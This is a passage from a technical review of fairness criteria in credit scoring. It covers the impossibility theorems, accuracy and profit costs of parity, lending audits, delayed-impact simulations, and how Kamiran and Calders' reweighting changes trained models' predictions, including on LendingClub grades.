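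Requiring only that groups have equal rates of correct grades (the diagonal of the confusion matrix) can miss serious unfairness. Suppose a model correctly grades 80% of true B borrowers among both White and Black applicants, but moves the remaining White borrowers up to A and the remaining Black borrowers down to E. The rates are equal, but the mistakes harm only Black borrowers.

Their version of predictive parity compares groups by the share of people assigned each grade who truly belong in it. Like equalized odds, it requires a true grade for each person. A lender that uses repayment as its label has only two true outcomes, so it should compare how grades are spread in each group, separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. For calibration, Hurlin and colleagues compare groups' repayment rates within each risk class.

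Many auditors instead merge the classes into two and apply the ordinary criteria. Grazioso and colleagues tested how this affects the measured gap. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on two data sets, neither about loans. For each criterion, they recorded the largest gap between any two groups in any class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On US census data with three classes based on income and education, the gap in demographic parity between men and women was 0.32. Merging the two higher classes reduced it to 0.05, and merging them before training the model reduced it to 0.02. Merging understated the gap most on data about students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. Combining the last two groups reduced the gap in predictive parity from 0.63 to 0.23. Merging sometimes had the opposite effect, and raised one gap in accuracy from 0.24 to 0.40.

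A two-class check compares one class with the rest, while the full measure takes the class with the largest gap. On the census data, checking each class against the others in turn and keeping the largest gap in demographic parity gives 0.32, the same as the full measure. A lender with six grades can therefore measure its gap in grade shares with six two-class checks. This is harder to do for equalized odds, because merging classes also mixes different kinds of mistakes.

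### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became famous through a dispute about criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The developer replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements could be true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data and 39% of the White ones had reoffended. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

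FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In lending, where the prediction is that an applicant will default and the lender refuses her, the symbols mean the following:

- p is the group's default rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the lender wrongly refuses.

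The identity follows from counting applicants. In a group of n applicants, p × n would default, and the lender refuses TPR × p × n of them. They are a share PPV of all refusals, so the lender refuses TPR × p × n / PPV applicants in total. A share 1 − PPV of that total would have repaid. Dividing the number of refused applicants who would have repaid by the (1 − p) × n good payers in the group gives the formula.

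The lender in the example has a PPV of 0.5 and a TPR of 0.6 in both groups. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.1 / 0.9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for White applicants and 0.2 / 0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%, for Black applicants. The lender's refusals are equally reliable for both groups, and it refuses the same share of future defaulters in each. But a Black applicant who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as a White applicant who would repay.

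The lender can remove that difference only by giving up one of the other two equalities. Suppose it lowers the Black false positive rate to 6.7%. If it still refuses 60% of the Black applicants who would default, then 69% of the Black applicants it refuses would have defaulted, compared with 50% of the White ones. It is therefore applying a looser standard to Black applicants. If it instead keeps the PPV at 0.5, it will refuse only 27% of the Black applicants who would default.

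Demographic parity and calibration conflict whenever two groups have different overall default rates, regardless of the number of grades. A group's overall default rate is the sum, over all grades, of the share of the group in that grade times the default rate in that grade. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same share in every grade, and calibration requires them to have the same default rate in every grade. If both conditions hold, the groups' overall default rates must be equal.

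Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict when the outcome is simply repayment or default. If two groups have different proportions of defaulters but the same distribution of predicted grades, equalized odds requires good payers and defaulters to have the same distribution too, which makes the grades useless for predicting default. Grazioso and colleagues found an exception when there are more than two true classes. If two groups differ only in the shares of members who truly belong in the middle and low grades, for example, a model that cannot tell those two grades apart can satisfy both criteria. They consider this exceedingly rare in practice.

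Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result for scores, with no cutoff involved. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
- People who default have the same average score in each group.
- People who do not default have the same average score in each group.

Their theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of people who repay and y the average score of people who default, each the same in every group. In a group with default rate p, the average score over everyone is (1 − p)x + py, and calibration makes this equal to p. Rearranging gives:

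(1 − p) x = p (1 − y)

If the base rate p is 10%, x must be one ninth of 1 − y, and if p is 20%, x must be one quarter of 1 − y. Both can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the score identifies every defaulter with certainty. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and the conditions are easy to meet, for example by giving everyone the same score.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

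American credit data are far from both exceptions. By age 30, serious delinquency is about twice as common among Black people as among White people, and predictions of default are rough. Coots and colleagues built a model from an online lender's full set of risk variables. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it assigned the defaulter the higher risk about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

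### What closing the gap costs in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders worked out how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce the gap in approval rates. They began with a perfect model, one that matches every label, and required the overall approval rate to stay the same. The smallest possible loss is:

loss of accuracy = 2 × (share of group 1) × (share of group 2) × (reduction in the gap)

When two groups make up 20% and 80% of applicants, closing the gap between them by one percentage point lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 percentage points.

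Among the 1,000 applicants, a perfect model would approve 80% of the Black group and 90% of the White group. To close this 10-point gap without changing the total number of approvals, the lender has to approve 16 Black applicants who would default and refuse 16 White applicants who would repay. Both groups then have an approval rate of 88%, and the lender makes 32 mistakes, an error rate of 3.2%. If the total can change, the lender can instead approve 20 Black applicants who would default, which makes 20 mistakes. Each point of the gap closed then adds 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, because the smaller group makes up 20% of the applicants.

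The loss in profit can be larger than the loss in accuracy, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, the 32 mistakes reduce its profit by about 11%.

Real models lose less accuracy than a perfect one would. If the lender changes decisions at random within each group, Kamiran and Calders multiply the loss by twice the model's accuracy minus one. At 75% accuracy, this cuts the loss from 0.32 to 0.16 points, because some of the changes correct mistakes. Changing the decisions nearest the cutoff loses even less. In their tests of this method, closing the first points of the gap reduced accuracy only slightly, and closing later points reduced it progressively more. These are best cases, since the lender has to use each applicant's race when it makes the decision.

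All of these losses measure disagreement with the labels, so they mean less when the labels are biased. Suppose prejudiced staff had wrongly recorded the 16 Black applicants as bad risks. Approving them would then be correct, and half of the 32 apparent mistakes would disappear. If staff had also wrongly recorded the 16 White applicants as good risks, none of the 32 would be real mistakes.

Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They use accuracy anyway because any other measure requires assumptions about which people the process mislabelled.

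### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues show the conflict in their audit of 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. They used a profit test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, loans to each group should earn about the same return. A group is overcharged for its risk if its loans earn more than other groups' loans, and undercharged if they earn less.

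They pooled each group's loans and calculated the yearly rate of return from the money lent and the repayments received. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, and loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers were therefore charged less than the other racial groups, and men less than women.

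Comparing default rates would not have shown this. Suppose a lender refuses all applicants with a risk above 10%, whatever their group. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ without any discrimination. The profit test avoids this problem because the interest rate should already make up for the difference in risk.

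The test assumes that lenders compete and care only about expected returns. The platform instead aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. This should have made loans to Black borrowers slightly more profitable than other loans, so it cannot explain the shortfall.

Another possibility is that Black borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Coots and colleagues checked this with a separate file of applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the first loan requested, and found the same gaps.

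The most likely cause is the risk model. The platform withheld its score, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt one from the same inputs, without using race or sex. The rebuilt model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It also slightly overestimated women's default risk. Differences in family support are one possible reason, but the audit could not establish the cause.

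Adding estimated race and sex to the model made it calibrated for every group and barely changed its overall ability to rank borrowers. Under the corrected model, the approval rate for Black applicants would fall by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. Approval rates for the other racial groups would rise by about 1 point.

The platform could not lawfully use that model, because setting prices or approvals by race is disparate treatment under US law, even when it makes the forecasts more accurate. The existing prices are also legally risky, because racial price differences that creditworthiness does not explain could count as disparate impact. Coots and colleagues suggest that the lender might look for other predictors that would close the gap, but nobody knows which would work.

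At this lender, improving calibration would widen the gap in approvals. Weights that equalise grades across racial groups would probably narrow that gap but make calibration worse. Whether the lender is unfair depends on the criterion, since its prices favour Black borrowers relative to their risk, but its average risk estimates still put them at a disadvantage.

### What happens after the loan

A loan can also leave its borrower worse off. Hurlin and colleagues argue that equal approval rates may cause more defaults in the protected group, and that a default probably does far more harm than a refusal. Whether equal approval rates help the group therefore depends on how many of the additional borrowers default.

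*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In the model, each applicant's score determines their chance of repayment. Repaying raises the score, defaulting lowers it by more, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The bank sets a cutoff for each group.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 5. The bank then breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default takes away 150, the borrower's expected score rises if the chance of repaying is above 67%. An applicant with a 75% chance loses the bank half a unit on average but can expect to gain about 19 points. An applicant with a 50% chance can expect to lose about 38 points.

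A bank that approves somewhat more applicants than would maximize its profit therefore raises the group's average score. If it approves many more, the gain disappears and the average eventually falls. Even when the average rises, some borrowers are worse off, since a quarter of those with a 75% chance of repaying will default and lose 150 points.

Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each make the disadvantaged group's average score rise, stagnate or fall. A bank that maximises profit without either criterion never causes a fall, provided that the chance of repayment it needs to make a profit is higher than the chance at which a borrower's score can be expected to rise, as it is with these numbers. Demographic parity is most likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses the least profit by leaving the large group's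 approval rate almost unchanged and raising the small group's rate to match.

Equal opportunity is safer in some settings because it approves fewer people, but it can also leave the disadvantaged group with fewer loans than it would get from a lender that only maximized profit. Liu and colleagues found no general rule for which criterion gives better outcomes.

Parity does better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because some of the additional borrowers are then safer than they look. Evidence on American scores suggests the opposite, since Black borrowers default more often than White borrowers with the same score. This weakens this argument for parity where the scores predict repayment, but the argument may still hold for a lender whose labels come from prejudiced staff.

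Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the bank maximise the group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. With the numbers above, it would approve applicants down to a 67% chance of repaying if it could do so within that limit. This requires a reliable estimate of how loans change scores. It also requires a separate cutoff for each race, which may be illegal.

Later work considers what the lender gains when its borrowers improve. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) evaluates each lending policy by the population it produces. Lending to applicants just below the bank's cutoff costs it almost nothing on average, and those who repay become better customers, so slightly looser lending can pay for itself.

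A simulation of 500,000 applicants used real credit scores and repayment rates for Black and White Americans. The fairness criterion that worked best aims to raise the worse-off group's approval rate without requiring lower approvals for the other group. Some extra lending to Black applicants reduced the lender's later losses. When repayment raised a score by a quarter as much as default lowered it, every policy with a Black cutoff above about 620 was worse than some fairer policy. The cutoff that maximised immediate profit was about 655. When repayment and default changed scores by the same amount, the 620 limit fell to about 550.

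The results were less favourable when the aim was to close the gap itself, as demographic parity requires. The lender then also raised the cutoff for White applicants, from about 600 to 700 at one setting. White applicants were the large majority, and the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. Both results cover one round of lending and depend on assumed changes in score, so they show what can happen but don't predict a particular lender's results.

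Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve while its policy harms borrowers. They considered an extreme case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. Approving more Black applicants then led to more defaults and lower scores. The lender's accuracy improved because it could correctly refuse people whose scores had fallen after they defaulted on its loans. A lender that adopts a fairness measure therefore needs to track borrowers' scores as well as its accuracy.

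Other simulations suggest that a single correction rarely lasts. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) used synthetic borrowers and found that racial gaps in credit scores persisted even under models that met fairness criteria. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, the simulated lender saw repayment only for approved borrowers. One badly tuned setting made the lender approve too many people, which produced a large accuracy gap between groups that were not equally qualified.

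*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a result by Fu and colleagues, who showed that a parity requirement can leave every group worse off, including the protected one, because it weakens a firm's incentive to invest in accurate models.

Some gaps may persist under any approval rule. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) identifies conditions under which no choice of cutoffs leads to equality in the long run, and others under which none can reduce inequality without harming the advantaged group. It therefore compares fairness rules with measures that act on borrowers directly, such as improving the disadvantaged group's scores before they apply for loans.

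## What the weights change in a trained model

How much of the balance in reweighted data carries over to the trained model depends mainly on whether the model uses race as an input and how well its other inputs predict the grade.

### How weights enter training

Logistic regression, a common model in credit scoring, multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results for each grade, and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 100%. Training looks for the coefficients with the lowest average loss:

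loss = (1 / n) × Σ w(s, c) × (−log p)

Here n is the number of borrowers, Σ sums over all borrowers, p is the probability the model gives to a borrower's actual grade, and w(s, c) is the weight for the borrower's group and grade. If p is 50%, the unweighted loss on that borrower is 0.69, and if p is 10%, it is 2.30. In the three-grade example, Black borrowers with a high grade have a weight of 1.8, so a loss of 2.30 on one of them counts as 4.14.

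A decision tree works with counts instead. Kamiran and Calders point out that weights fit any method based on counts, because a sum of weights can replace a number of people. The tree chooses questions that make the grades within each subset of borrowers as uniform as possible. A common measure is the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a subset produce different grades.

The impurity of the whole three-grade file is 0.635, and splitting the unweighted file by race lowers the average to 0.615. In the weighted file, both races have the same share of every grade, so splitting by race does not lower the impurity and the tree will not split on race first. It may still do so further down, because the weights balance the whole file but not every subset of it, such as borrowers with high incomes.

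Each chain of questions ends in a leaf, which gives its borrowers the grade with the largest weighted count. The weights probably change these grades more than they change the questions. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved that, with two outcomes, one impurity measure leads to the same question however common each outcome is, and argued that the effect on other measures is usually small. The proof covers weights that depend only on the outcome, so it applies to reweighted data only in branches that contain a single race. Elkan also warned that pruning, which cuts back a tree after it has grown, is highly sensitive to how common each outcome is.

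### When race is an input

Suppose 100 Black borrowers have identical inputs, and 20 of them hold a high grade, 30 a middle grade and 50 a low grade. The model has to give all 100 the same probabilities. Without weights, the loss is lowest when those probabilities match the actual shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. With the three-grade weights of 1.8, 1 and 0.5, the same borrowers count as 36, 30 and 25, or 91 in total, and the loss is lowest at about 40%, 33% and 27%. A tree would reach the same weighted shares in a leaf that held only these borrowers.

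The general rule is:

new probability of grade c = w(s, c) × old probability of grade c / total

The total is the sum of the products over all grades, so the new probabilities add up to 100%. The rule is exact for a model that can fit every combination of inputs and has plenty of data, and approximate for other models.

A White applicant with the same original probabilities would move the other way, to 16%, 26% and 58%. If the lender assigns the most probable grade, the White applicant stays at low, while the Black applicant moves from low to high, skipping middle.

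Multiplying by the weight replaces the group's own mix of grades in the prediction with the overall mix. Elkan derived the same correction for two outcomes, to make a model's probabilities accurate for a population with a different base rate. In reweighting, each group's real base rate stays the same, so the correction makes accurate probabilities wrong.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, 20% of Black and 10% of White applicants would default, or 12% overall. After reweighting, the model is no longer calibrated, because for applicants with a real default risk of 50%, it predicts a risk of 35% if they are Black and 55% if they are White.

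The weights change a prediction most when it is uncertain. For a Black applicant in the same pool, a predicted risk of 98% falls only to 96%, and a risk of 0% or 100% does not change. The weights would therefore leave the racial gap unchanged in a model that predicted every grade perfectly. If race were the model's only useful input, it would give every Black borrower in the three-grade example probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%, and the weights would change these to 45%, 35% and 20%, the same as for White borrowers. The better the lender's model predicts, the less the balance in the reweighted training data carries over to its predictions.

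### When race is not an input

Without race as an input, the model gives everyone with the same features the same probabilities. The weights still enter through the training data. Among past borrowers with those features and grade c, the weighted count is the number of people times their average weight, so:

new probability of grade c = average weight × old probability of grade c / total

The average includes borrowers of every race with the same features and grade. The table applies both rules to applicants who start at 20%, 30% and 50%. In the last two rows, Black borrowers make up the stated share of each grade among past borrowers with the applicant's features.

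| Applicant | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before weighting | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Black, race is an input | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| White, race is an input | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Either race, features shared by 50% Black borrowers | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Either race, features shared by 5% Black borrowers | 17% | 26% | 57% |

The weights help White applicants whose features are common among Black borrowers and hurt Black applicants whose features are common among White borrowers, even though the lender adopted the method to help Black applicants.

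Weighting can also have no effect on a model that does not use race. The weights of all borrowers with a given grade average 1. If each combination of features is equally common among Black and White borrowers with the same grade, the weights also average 1 for every combination within that grade, so the probabilities do not change. A weighted model that uses race would then make the same predictions as an unweighted model that does not, because race adds only information about each group's mix of grades, and the weights remove it. A lender that cannot use race in its decisions would gain nothing from weighting beyond what it gets from deleting the race column. Weighting helps such a lender only to the extent that its other inputs reveal race among borrowers with the same grade.

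Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, call applicants "masked" if their features look typical of the other group. For decisions with two outcomes, they studied the most accurate rule that keeps the gap between two groups within a set limit. Their rule does not use Kamiran and Calders' weights, but without race as an input it also has to rely on applicants' features.

Yang and colleagues proved that when race is an input, the rule never lowers the disadvantaged group's approval rate or raises the other group's. But the share of approved people in the disadvantaged group who are truly qualified can only fall or stay the same.

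Without race as an input, the rule can raise or lower the approval rates of both groups together. Suppose a pool of 800 White and 200 Black applicants includes 95 White and five Black applicants who share features typical of White borrowers and score just above the cutoff. If the lender refuses all 100, the White approval rate falls by 11.9 percentage points and the Black rate by 2.5. The gap narrows by 9.4 points, although no one gains a loan. Whether this happens depends on which features are common near the cutoff, so a lender has to check each group's approval rate as well as the gap.

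### A simulation with accurate labels

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested Kamiran and Calders' weights on simulated people whose true outcomes they knew. They ran the simulation 3,000 times, each time drawing 10,000 people for each of six conditions. One group made up 20% or 50% of the people, and its rate of the event to predict was lower than, equal to or higher than the other group's. The event's rate ranged from 7% to 13.5%.

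The experiment used two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, two methods that combine many trees, and a small neural network. Each model was trained with and without weights on 7,000 of the people and tested on the other 3,000. All six had group membership as an input.

The paper's examples come mostly from health care, where a missed case is an ill person the model failed to flag. In lending, a missed case is a default the model did not predict. In the condition closest to American credit data, 13.5% of the small group and 10% of the large group would default. The table shows the results for ordinary logistic regression.

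| Measure | No weights | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small group, predicted to default | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Large group, predicted to default | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Small group, defaults missed | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Large group, defaults missed | 41.0% | 38.9% |

The gap in predicted defaults fell only by about half, from 4.1 to 2.1 points. The gap in missed defaults fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but 74% of that reduction came from missing more defaults in the small group. The gaps alone would make this look like a clear success. Overall accuracy would not show the additional missed defaults either, since it changed by less than 0.1 points for every model in every condition.

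A missed default is bad for the lender, but the borrower gets a loan or a better grade. Per 10,000 members of the small group, the weighted model predicted about 154 fewer defaults and missed 82 more. If the lender approves everyone whom the model expects to repay, 72 of the 154 additional borrowers would repay and 82 would default. So many would default because the models predicted default only when the risk was above 50%. A real lender would use a much lower cutoff, and a smaller share of its additional borrowers would default.

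Ionescu and colleagues give the size of the shift for logistic regression with group membership as an input. The weights change a group's predicted log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by the overall log-odds minus the group's own. When the group with the higher base rate is small, the shift is −0.26. When it is large, the shift is only −0.07, because the overall rate is then close to its own. The miss rate rose by 6.1 points for the small group and 2.0 points for the large one.

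The same shift acts like a separate cutoff for each group. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it in effect refuses members of the small group above a real risk of 12.6% and members of the large group above 9.3%.

The gap in predicted defaults survives partly because the model is good at its job. If the weighted model catches the same share of defaulters in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of good payers, then:

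remaining gap = difference in default rates × (share of defaulters flagged − share of good payers flagged)

In the simulation, the weighted model flagged about 62% of defaulters and 3% of good payers, a difference of 0.59. The formula gives 3.5 × 0.59, or 2.1 points, which matches the result. Credit models predict default less well than these models predicted the simulated event, so the weights would probably close more of the gap in a credit model that has race as an input.

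The other models followed the same pattern, and the small group's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree was a partial exception because its miss rates in the two groups were only 0.3 points apart without weights, and the weights created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

The simulation shows the effect of the weights when race is an input and the labels are correct, a narrower case than most lenders face. Unlike the inputs in credit data, the other three inputs had the same distribution in both groups, so leaving out group membership would have closed the gap in predictions without any weights.

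### Why other fairness criteria may not improve

The weights are designed to achieve demographic parity, so any improvement in error rates is a by-product. Error rates improve, for example, when people with the same grade have the same distribution of features regardless of race, as Xi and Yu assumed in their proof. The weighted model then satisfies equalized odds but still falls short of demographic parity, as the formula for the remaining gap shows.

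Results on real data are similarly mixed. In *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) applied the weights to five kinds of model on US income data and on the COMPAS data. The decision tree's gaps in error rates disappeared, but its gap in the rate of favourable predictions did not. Logistic regression, nearest neighbours (which copies the most similar past cases) and naive Bayes (which treats each input as separate evidence) changed little in most tests. But in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, logistic regression responded more strongly than the decision tree, so a lender cannot predict the effect of the weights from the type of model alone.

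A lender that wants equal opportunity or equalized odds needs different weights. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method that trains a model, measures its error rates in each group, adjusts the weights and trains again. If the model approves too few of a group's good payers, the method raises the weight on that group's good payers. For equalized odds, it also raises the weight on a group's defaulters if the model approves too many of them. These weights depend on the model's errors, so the lender has to recompute them for each new model.

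The case for weights based on counts is stronger when the labels are wrong. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a case in which some qualified members of one group are wrongly given unfavourable labels. The remedy is to raise the weight on that group's remaining favourable labels until they make up the same share as in the other group. Under certain conditions, either training with these weights or requiring equal opportunity recovers the most accurate classifier for the true labels, but requiring demographic parity or equalized odds on the biased data does not. The reweighting makes sense only if the two groups have equal shares of qualified people.

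### Weights in very flexible models

The effect of the weights can also fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, weighting the two classes by ratios of up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to how many images the networks labelled as dogs. The same happened when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

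A large network can classify every training example correctly, and its loss on all of them then shrinks towards zero, so the loss stays small even when multiplied by 256. For simple linear models, theory shows that training ends with the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Weights don't change where the examples lie, so they don't change this boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to explain why the effect of the weights fades in deep networks.

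Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of the weights with L2 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients, but the strength of that effect then depended on the size of the penalty, which has no obvious link to fairness. Vo (2025) repeated the tests in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and found that the penalty helped only when the two classes were equally common. When one class was more common, weighting brought no improvement, with or without the penalty.

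Weights can still help if training stops early. In the newest work, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network first learned to tell the common digits apart and separated the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends at the same point with or without weights, so the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

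These studies weighted classes rather than races, and none used loan data. Weights are less likely to stop mattering in a credit model, because borrowers with nearly the same records often have different outcomes, and a small model cannot fit them all. In Vo's artificial data set, which a straight line could not divide, the weights still changed the results of logistic regression after 10,000 passes, but not those of a neural network. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, a network with two small layers responded to the weights almost as strongly as logistic regression did. A very deep decision tree is more of a concern, because if every borrower in a leaf has the same grade, no weight can change that leaf's label.

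Models with somewhat fewer coefficients than training examples fall between these cases. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining only the last layer of a large network and found that weights still work for such models but need to be larger than usual. If one class makes up 20% of the examples, its standard weight is 4, the other class's share divided by its own. With one coefficient for every five examples, their formula gives 7. With more than two coefficients for every five examples, no weight equalises the error rates of the two classes.

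For a logistic regression with 50 inputs and 50,000 borrowers, the formula gives 4.01, so the standard weight is almost exactly right. A lender that retrains the last layer of a large network on a few thousand loans could need much larger weights. Dropping examples from the larger class also equalises the error rates, but in Stromberg and colleagues' analysis it left both classes with higher error than the best weights did.

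## What experiments on loan data found

Most experiments with reweighting on loan data have only two outcomes, such as repaid and defaulted, and use age or sex as the protected attribute. *A Fairness Approach to Mitigating Racial Bias of Credit Scoring Models* (Shih and Chin, 2023) reports an experiment that applied the weights to several credit grades at once to try to reduce a racial gap. *LendingClub Credit Scoring* (Chin, 2024), a master's thesis at National Taiwan Normal University, describes the project in more detail.

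### Several grades and 2.4 million loans

Chin's dataset contains 2,426,255 loans from LendingClub. The models learned to predict the grade, from A to G, that LendingClub had given each loan. The dataset doesn't include race, so Chin added census data on the racial make-up of each region and sorted borrowers into a privileged and an unprivileged group.

Chin first tested whether incomes, debts and other variables differed between the two groups, and found significant differences. In a file this large, even a correlation of 0.0013 passes the usual significance test, so Chin also calculated effect sizes, which measure how strongly each variable is linked to the group.

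Chin extended the reweighting formula to several grades, so two groups and seven grades would need 14 weights. The models were decision trees built with C5.0, a program that accepts both weights and costs. Chin built three sets of them:

- The first set used neither ZIP codes nor regional statistics.
- The second set added ZIP codes.
- The third set used regional unemployment rates and the regional share of people without insurance.

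The group label comes from the borrower's region, so a tree can largely infer a borrower's group from ZIP codes. The second set therefore resembles lending with race as an input, and the first resembles lending without it.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Chin judged the models by accuracy, average cost and unfairness. Accuracy counts every wrong grade equally, which makes it a poor measure for lending. Wang, Kou and Peng (2021), in *Multi-class misclassification cost matrix for credit ratings in peer-to-peer lending*, point out that online lending has several credit classes and that the cost of a mistake varies widely between them. For example, giving an A to a borrower who belongs in C costs investors more than giving an A to one who belongs in B.

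A misclassification cost matrix lists the cost of every possible mistake. The one below uses three grades and invented costs.

| True grade | Assigned high | Assigned middle | Assigned low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Grading a borrower too high costs the most, because the interest rate is then too low to cover losses from defaults. If the grade is too low, the lender may only lose the borrower to a competitor. A model's average cost is the total cost of its mistakes divided by the number of loans.

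In cost-sensitive training, a tree gives each leaf the grade with the lowest expected cost instead of the most common grade. Suppose 20% of the borrowers in a leaf belong in the high grade, 30% in the middle and 50% in the low. The expected costs are:

- High: 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.6
- Middle: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7
- Low: 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7

A fairness weight depends on a borrower's group and true grade, and it determines how many people that borrower counts for in a leaf. The costs, which depend on the true grade and the assigned one, then determine which grade the leaf gets.

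The costs can cancel much of the weights' effect. In the earlier example, the weights changed a Black applicant's probabilities for the high, middle and low grades from 20%, 30% and 50% to about 40%, 33% and 27%, which moved her from the low grade to the high one. With the costs above, the expected cost is 2.3 for the high grade, 1.2 for the middle and 1.1 for the low, so she stays in the low grade.

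A lender whose software accepts weights but not misclassification costs can multiply the weight of everyone in a grade by one factor without disturbing the balance between groups. If the factor is k, each cell in that grade totals G × R × k / N, so all groups still have the same mix of grades as one another. In the three-grade file, doubling the weights for the low grade gives both races 37.5% high, 29.2% middle and 33.3% low. But a single factor cannot penalize grading a low borrower as high more than grading them as middle.

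### The reported gains and their limits

Shih and Chin report that reweighting reduced both unfairness and average cost. Adding cost-sensitive training reduced the cost further and kept the fairness gain. The abstracts of the paper and the thesis give the direction of these results but no figures. The Chinese abstract of the thesis, unlike the English one, includes the condition that reweighting helped in models without the additional alternative variables.

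Average cost fell, which is surprising because the weights pull a model's predictions away from the real shares of each grade. Cost may have fallen because the unweighted tree was not trained to minimize it. Suppose a White applicant has a 40% chance of belonging in the high grade, 25% in the middle and 35% in the low. An ordinary tree grades her high, at an expected cost of 2.6. The weights for White borrowers make low the most common grade in her leaf, so the weighted tree grades her low, at a real expected cost of 1.05. If this happened often, lower grades for privileged borrowers reduced costs and closed part of the gap.

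The study counts a prediction as a mistake when it differs from LendingClub's own grade, so average cost measures the cost assigned to those differences, not money lost to defaults. If LendingClub graded some borrowers unfairly, a model that copied those grades would still have high accuracy and low average cost. LendingClub's files also record repayment, so a follow-up could check whether borrowers who moved up a grade because of the weights repaid as often as others in that grade.

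The race label describes a borrower's region, so it is wrong for many individuals. Higher grades for White borrowers in mostly Black regions would reduce the measured gap as much as higher grades for Black borrowers would. The same label determines both the weights and the measured gap, so the test cannot reveal errors in the label. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that reweighting can handle many grades and millions of loans and can shrink the gap between the groups it is given.

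### Reweighting with two outcomes

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Of the lender's borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within a year. Alcarva estimated each applicant's "ethno-socioeconomic" group from surname and ZIP code area.

Alcarva's measures of predictive performance include the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen good payer. The model that Coots and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.67.

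Without any correction, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.67. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85, above the four-fifths benchmark, and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points to 0.723. An uncorrected neural network had an AUC of 0.792 but a ratio of only 0.58. A lender that chose the reweighted regression over the network would therefore lose 6.9 points of AUC.

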